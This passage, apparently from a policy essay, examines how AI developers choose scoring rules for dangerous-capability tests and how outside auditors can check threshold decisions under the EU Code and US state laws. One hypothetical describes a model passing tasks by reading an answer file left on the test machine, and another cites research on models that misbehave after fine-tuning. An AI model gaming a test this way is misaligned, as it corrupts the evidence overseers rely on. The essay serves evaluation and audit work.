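How well the method works depends on the list of options, and someone has to judge which ones are reasonable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn against including options that are clearly worse than others or that answer a different question. When they simulated data with a true effect of 0.20 and analysed it in 1,216 ways without filtering out the poor ones, the median estimate was 0.01. If a study involves five choices between two options, and one option is always better, only 1 of the 32 possible combinations makes the better choice every time.

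By this standard, intervals that treat all attempts as independent should stay out of the table. The weaker elicitation should probably go too once testers have found a better one, since an attacker could also find it. That leaves 12 readings, 9 of them above the cut-off. Choosing a scoring rule is harder because average success and pass@10 describe different threats. The developer should choose the rule that fits the threat its policy addresses, not count how many readings favour each verdict.

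The 15 out of 24 also does not mean a 63% chance that the model is dangerous, because the share depends on which analyses are included. Pass@5 and pass@10 lead to the same verdicts throughout the table, so dropping one would change the count to 10 out of 18. A developer that wanted a lower share could add several strict scoring rules that differ only slightly from one another. Steegen and colleagues set no minimum share of analyses that would make a finding robust.

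### Use in AI evaluation

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) introduced the method to machine learning as a way to check whether a technique works in general or only in the set-up its inventors chose. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) applied the method to fairness and found that a single model's score varied widely with decisions about how to evaluate it.

The most extensive use in safety testing is in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which scored 60,112 responses from six models to test whether the software around a model changes its results on safety benchmarks. Software that splits a question into parts and answers them separately lowered the measured safety rate by 7.3 points, and the effect was significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis. Adding a second agent to criticise the answers lowered the rate by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but most of the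 384 versions in a wider, exploratory set showed a significant improvement. Reporting only one version would have hidden this disagreement. Gringras also found that identifying refusals by keywords, instead of having a language model judge them, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Changing how answers are graded can move a score across a threshold even when the answers stay the same. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) rescored identical outputs from models that misbehaved because of further training. The measured rate of misbehaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the grading and whether a score exactly on the boundary counted. A developer with a limit of 5% or 10% could have reported the same outputs as either within the limit or over it.

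A total score can also stay nearly the same while individual results change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had a language model compare two sets of answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same instructions. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Such changes matter for any scoring rule that depends on which tasks the model solved. In the invented example, the middle eight tasks account for 16 successes. If the model had instead solved two of those tasks eight times each and the other six never, the average would still be 38%, but pass@10 would fall from 70% to 40%.

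Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternative set-ups in advance, repeating each one and reporting all the results. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AISI, raises similar concerns about using language models to read the long records that AI agents produce. It points out that analysts can choose the model, the marking scheme and the unit of analysis, and argues that analysts must measure how much these choices affect their findings.

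### Honest ambiguity or a convenient choice

Suppose two developers test identical models and get the results in the invented example. One decided in January that "can complete" meant average success per attempt, because its policy concerned attackers who get only one chance. The other calculated all four scores after the results arrived in March, and chose the average because it was below the 50% cut-off. Both publish the same sentence, saying that the model scored 38%, which is below the cut-off, and both can give the same good reason for using the average. A reader couldn't tell from the reports which developer chose its measure before seeing the results.

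The second developer need not be dishonest. A tester who sees 38% may sincerely believe that average success was always the natural measure, and might have believed the same of another rule if the average had been 55%. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) quotes the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who say that even researchers who run a single analysis, without calculating any alternatives, have a problem if they would have made different choices with different data.

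*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can affect results. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another. Vaccaro notes that published work often doesn't mention the prompts, models and rules that were rejected.

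AI has made it easier to search for a convenient interpretation of the same results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis reached different conclusions using defensible methods, and the researchers could steer those conclusions. One objection to registering plans in advance is that AI experiments are so cheap that anyone can repeat them. Vaccaro replies that low costs also make it easier to search for a favourable result, and that repeating the published analysis does not reveal the analyses run before it.

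A plan registered in January would have shown that the first developer chose before it saw the score. It would also have exposed any later change. Gringras, for example, registered a plan for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 versions of the analysis, ran the 18 and the 384 instead, and listed this among the departures from the plan. Gringras describes such registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

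But planning an arbitrary choice in advance doesn't make it less arbitrary. Steegen and colleagues point out that registering one analysis leaves the results of the others hidden. The first developer could report its 38% honestly, but its readers would not know that pass@10 was 70%.

Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of analyses, and Vaccaro adds that researchers should also register how they will combine the results. A developer making a release decision could name one reading that determines the verdict and promise to publish the rest. Alternatively, it could count the model as above the cut-off if any reading on a fixed list puts it there. This second rule would require safeguards in the invented example, even if the list contained only the four scoring rules and the original 200 attempts.

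## What an auditor needs to check a threshold decision

If two developers report the same score but only one chose its scoring rule before the test, the evidence of which one did is in their internal files. An auditor is an outsider who reads those files and publishes a conclusion. The auditor may also test the model, but the main job is to check whether the developer's verdict follows from its own plan and results.

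### Eight steps

| Step | Record and access needed | Fault it can reveal | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the policy and evaluation plan as they stood before testing | Dated copies with their full edit history | A cut-off or scoring rule chosen after the score | Assume the developer made every choice afterwards, and rely more on step 7 |
| 2. Match the tested model to the released one | Fingerprints of both sets of weights, the settings, and the training record of any copy that doesn't refuse | Results from an older or weaker model | The score can raise an alarm but can't clear the released model |
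| 3. Inspect the task list | Every task written for the test, with a date and reason for each removal | Removal of tasks the model could solve | Assume the model solved every task that disappeared |
| 4. Recompute the score | A log entry for each attempt, plus computing records, but not the questions | Arithmetic errors, crashes counted as failures, unreported runs | Treat the score as a claim that can't support a verdict of "below" |
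| 5. Read a random sample of transcripts | Complete transcripts, the right to draw the sample, and an expert in the field | Broken tools, refusals, wrong grading, poor prompts | Nobody can tell a weak model from a bad test, so the developer hasn't ruled out the capability |
| 6. Rerun part of the test | The same model, software and tasks, with a computing budget | Results that depend on an undocumented set-up | Report the result as unreproduced and require a wider margin below the cut-off |
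| 7. Repeat the analysis under other reasonable choices | The log from step 4 and the scoring code | A verdict that rests on one convenient choice | Report that the verdict may depend on choices nobody can check |
| 8. Trace the decision | The decision memo, earlier drafts, written dissents, and interviews | A warning nobody answered, or a decision made before the results | Record a failure of procedure, even if the score was right |

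An auditor has to count a missing record against a finding that a model is below the threshold, because otherwise a developer could benefit from losing records. The auditor can be more lenient if the developer has already applied the stronger safeguards, since a mistaken finding would then do less harm.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its model succeeded in 105 of 280 attempts, or 37.5%, which is below the 40% cut-off. The plan called for 60 tasks with five attempts at each, but the report covers only 56. The auditor finds the other four tasks in the log, where the model succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. Including them would give 122 successes in 300 attempts, or 40.7%. The transcripts show that all 17 successes came from an answer file left on the test machine, so the developer was right to drop those tasks, although it should have said so. From the log alone, the auditor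 could have wrongly concluded that the developer was hiding a result above the cut-off.

The log also shows that 15 of the 280 attempts ended in a server crash and that testers counted them as failures. When the auditor reruns those 15, the model succeeds in 8, which raises the score to 113 out of 280, or 40.4%, above the cut-off. The mistake changed the verdict, but it was made in good faith, so an auditor who looked only for suspicious choices would have missed it.

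If the log for the four dropped tasks had been lost, the auditor would have had to count all 20 attempts as successes. That alone would have put the model above the cut-off, at 41.7%.

A log of one test run can be accurate but omit other runs. Suppose a model's true score is 41%, the cut-off is 40%, and random variation typically moves a result by 2 points. A single run has a 31% chance of scoring below the cut-off. If testers run the test three times and keep the lowest score, the chance rises to 67%. The log of the chosen run would show no error, but the computing records would show three times the expected use.

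The auditor has to match model versions by comparing their weights, because developers often give several versions the same name. A copy trained not to refuse will have different weights from the released model, so the auditor also needs to see which version it was trained from.

The number of transcripts an auditor should read depends on how common a fault they want to catch. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to give regulators at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a broken tool ruined 10% of the attempts, five random transcripts would have a 41% chance of including a ruined attempt, and the auditor would need 29 for a 95% chance. When a developer argues that a model is below a threshold, the auditor should read mostly failed attempts, because those can reveal weak elicitation.

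Rerunning an evaluation catches large errors more reliably than small ones. Suppose the model succeeded in 38 of 100 attempts, and the auditor repeats all 100. Chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 13 points. A rerun of this size would probably expose an error such as a wrong model or a missing tool, but it couldn't show whether the true score is two points above or below a cut-off.

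In step 7, the auditor may find that another reasonable scoring rule gives the opposite verdict. If the developer fixed its rule in advance, the original verdict stands procedurally, but the auditor should also publish the other result. To check the decision itself, the auditor compares the dates of the results, the memo and the release announcement, and looks for objections that nobody answered in writing. At OpenAI, where an advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides, the auditor would need both the recommendation and the decision.

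### Following a rule and having a good one

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its procedure mostly through records and arithmetic, but judging whether the procedure was adequate requires someone who understands the danger, such as a virologist or a security researcher. For example, an auditor could have confirmed every figure in Anthropic's uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 without noticing that no model could have reached the upper cut-off.

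The EU Code requires developers that sign it to assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The assessment must cover both "adequacy", whether the measures suit the risks, and "adherence", whether the company kept to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should assess both, and should define their own metrics where necessary instead of only validating the company's.

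The auditor should publish one opinion on whether the company followed its stated procedure and another on whether its decision was sound. If the auditor gave a single verdict, the company could announce that it had passed an independent audit when the auditor had confirmed only that its testers carried out a weak test correctly. A company can also make a sensible decision without a checkable rule, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4.

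To judge adequacy, the auditor can first check how a model already known to have the ability performs on the test. The auditor can then examine the evidence for the cut-off, such as a trial with real novices or at least a survey that reports the spread of answers. The auditor also has to decide whether the testers put in as much effort as the attacker named in the policy would. Competent auditors may disagree on these points, so the auditor should include the reasoning in the opinion and describe what evidence would change it.

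### What the rules require

None of the main rules on these policies sets a numerical threshold or requires a full measurement specification.

| Rule | Must the developer state how it measures? | What outsiders can hold it to | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary) | Partly: risk tiers must be "measurable" | Its framework and a detailed report to the regulator | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
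| California, SB 53 | No: it describes its approach to thresholds | Its own framework and honest statements about it | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | No: it describes "in detail" how it handles thresholds | The same, from January 2027 | None required, but the regulator can add reporting duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No: it describes its approach to thresholds | The same, from January 2028 | Annual audit of compliance, from January 2028 |

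The EU Code comes closest to requiring a specification. For the main dangers, developers must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. But the Code does not define "measurable", and it accepts risk estimates in words such as "moderate". It mentions large samples and statistical significance only as examples of how a developer might show that its results are sound.

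Under the Code's appendix on model evaluations, testers should match likely misusers' skill at elicitation and have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its written reasoning. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search or the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier model. To count as similarly safe, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on certain benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The Code doesn't define "negligible", and a small benchmark could easily miss a real improvement.

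The European AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, receives the developer's report without redactions except those that national security laws require. The report must contain all relevant results, the methods of scoring and elicitation, the reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions that would invalidate those reasons. The office could use this material to do much of steps 3, 5 and 8. Steps 1 and 4 would be harder because the Code does not expressly require a plan fixed before testing or a log of every attempt. The public gets at most a summary of the report. The Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying law in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with that law.

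The **California** Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a framework describing how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds". When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and the results. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance, but a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

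The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments in an earlier version of the bill that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and, from 2030, to undergo annual outside audits. The enacted law doesn't require audits or a separate announcement when a model crosses a threshold.

**New York** copied most of California's text. Governor Kathy Hochul had criticised the original RAISE Act for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act is no more specific about measurement. However, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, and lets a new office in the state's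 financial regulator write further reporting rules. The office could use that power to ask for attempts per task, cut-offs and decision rules without a new law.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the use of outside assessors in both states as a "self-described policy commitment". A developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor.

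The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report has to cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the state of the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

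This audit covers compliance with the law's duties on frameworks and disclosure, which include following the company's own framework. The auditor can recommend better processes for ensuring compliance but has no duty to judge whether a threshold is sensible.

### When the promise is vague

Suppose one developer's framework promises ten attempts at each of 150 tasks, but its testers make only eight. The developer has broken its framework, and in New York or Illinois it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A second developer promises "appropriate testing" and makes one attempt at each of 20 tasks. It has probably complied with its framework, even though it did far less testing.

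A vague threshold also makes the ban on false statements harder to enforce. If a developer falsely stated that "the model scored below 40%", a regulator could disprove it by producing the log. "The model does not provide meaningful assistance" would be much harder to disprove, because the developer could argue that its interpretation was reasonable.

These laws therefore give developers a reason to remove numbers from their policies, though nothing shows that xAI removed its two limits for that reason. All three states require a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, which makes a removal visible but doesn't prevent it. New York's requirement for detail is more useful, provided its regulator is willing to rule that an undefined word such as "meaningful" isn't detailed enough.

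In Illinois, the auditor could deal with vague wording by stating what the audit could not establish. The auditor could report that the developer carried out an assessment and reached a verdict, but that the developer's framework contains no rule for checking that verdict. This would be more useful to readers than a report saying only that the developer complied, and the law does not prevent it.

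More rules may follow. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that directs officials to study a similar system. Illinois would let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, but only if that standard included audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

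### What outsiders have checked so far

Reviewers in 2025 and 2026 had very different levels of access, and none of the reviews below was an audit of all eight steps.

Reed and colleagues examined three companies' biology tests using only public documents. The documents were enough to find missing confidence intervals and human baselines, but they couldn't have revealed a dropped task or a model mix-up, because neither would appear in a published report.

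Other reviewers had access to the models. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra. Their tests produced valuable new evidence about what the models could do, but that is different from checking the developer's own evidence. Irregular's results don't show how many targets OpenAI's experts had tried or how they chose them.

METR came closest to an audit in its reviews of Anthropic's work on automated research. With the private version of the August 2026 report, it could recalculate the company's figures and judge for itself whether the models had crossed the threshold. This is close to steps 4 and 7, and it required private access. METR could also disagree with Anthropic publicly, although the company's redactions kept readers from following all of METR's reasoning.

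Access like METR's is unusual. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. When developers share more, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Readers who see that an outside group "reviewed" a model therefore know very little about the review unless the group also states what information and access it received.

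### Proposals for standard audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

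The eight steps seem to fit level 2. An auditor who recomputes a score from a log no longer has to trust the company's arithmetic, but still has to trust that nobody forged the log. Comparing the log with computing records and rerunning some attempts makes forgery harder but not impossible, because the company also controls those records and the machines.

A company-wide label such as "level 2" could mislead readers if the auditor had examined only some dangers closely. The audit report should therefore state which verdicts the auditor checked and how many of the steps the auditor could carry out for each.

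STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes a template for developers and a guide that outsiders can use to score a finished report. A developer that followed the standard would publish much of what an auditor needs to begin. But a report can get a full score and still contain a wrong number, so STREAM works best as a list of claims for the auditor to verify.

METR (2025) has also published a model safety framework that any company may copy. It combines example language with blanks for a company to fill in, and includes standards for the testers, their resources and the rigour of their evaluations. METR notes that the framework isn't necessarily ideal. A shared structure would make policies easier to compare and make it obvious when a company had left a blank empty. Filling in the blanks is the hard part, though, and a company could still use a vague phrase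 such as "significant uplift". Attaching a dated evaluation plan for each major model would give an auditor something specific to check.

### Dangerous questions, trade secrets and release dates

Developers have good reasons not to share biology questions, or transcripts from a model that answers them freely, but an auditor can do most of the audit without them. The auditor can recompute every score from a table of task numbers and outcomes, and can also check dates, model fingerprints, cut-offs and decision memos.

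Reading transcripts and rerunning tests require access to dangerous material. A small team of vetted specialists can do this work at the developer's offices while a statistician elsewhere analyses the numbered results. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, as well as AI-written summaries of material too sensitive to share. Summaries are a weaker substitute because the auditor would have to test whether the summarising model included the right things.

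Trade secrets are harder to handle because they affect what the auditor may publish as well as see. Illinois lets developers require review on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits may be reasonable for model weights or training methods, but the auditor needs to keep a record of the calculations to defend the conclusion later. The developer and the auditor should agree before the audit that the auditor may keep the code, the totals and a list of missing records.

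The auditor and the company should also agree in advance on what will be public. The number of tasks and attempts, the score, the cut-off and the decision rule reveal little about how a company trains its models. If a company insists on keeping one of these secret, as it might with a measure of its own research speed, the auditor should state whether the redacted report still contains enough to support the conclusion. A full list of these details would have helped readers of METR's work on Anthropic.

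Twenty business days is four weeks, and a developer may not want to delay a release that long while its competitors release new models. But the auditor can do much of the work while the new model is still in training, including collecting the plan, inspecting the tasks, learning the software and practising on the previous model. After the final test, matching the weights and recomputing the scores should be quick if the records are complete, but reading and rerunning take longer. A developer in a hurry could release the model with the stronger safeguards and remove them if the auditor later confirms that the model is below the threshold. This works less well at the highest thresholds, where the safeguards may take months to build.

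An annual audit, like the one in Illinois, can't replace a check before release. An auditor might not examine a model released in January until the following year, when the developer may have replaced it. Annual audits are better suited to internal controls and record-keeping, which change slowly. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and treating a finding as out of date once its assumptions no longer hold.

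### Who chooses the auditor

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. An auditor that hopes for repeat business therefore has a reason to interpret "substantially complied" leniently.

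The EU Code defines independence more broadly, excluding evaluators that depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management. An auditor that earned most of its income from one company would struggle to meet this definition. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a leading developer or hope to do so. A very strict rule could exclude everyone qualified to do the work.

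Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can penalise the firms that audit US public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they want to create, but they also know from experience what developers withhold.

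Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would be the most useful change. A regulator could collect fees from all large developers and assign auditors for fixed terms of several years. Until that happens, a developer could let its board choose the auditor, commit to the same one for three years and publish the reason for any early dismissal. Auditors could also rerun a few of one another's checks each year. If a second auditor repeatedly found crashed attempts or dropped tasks that the first had missed, the public would have evidence about the quality of the audits.
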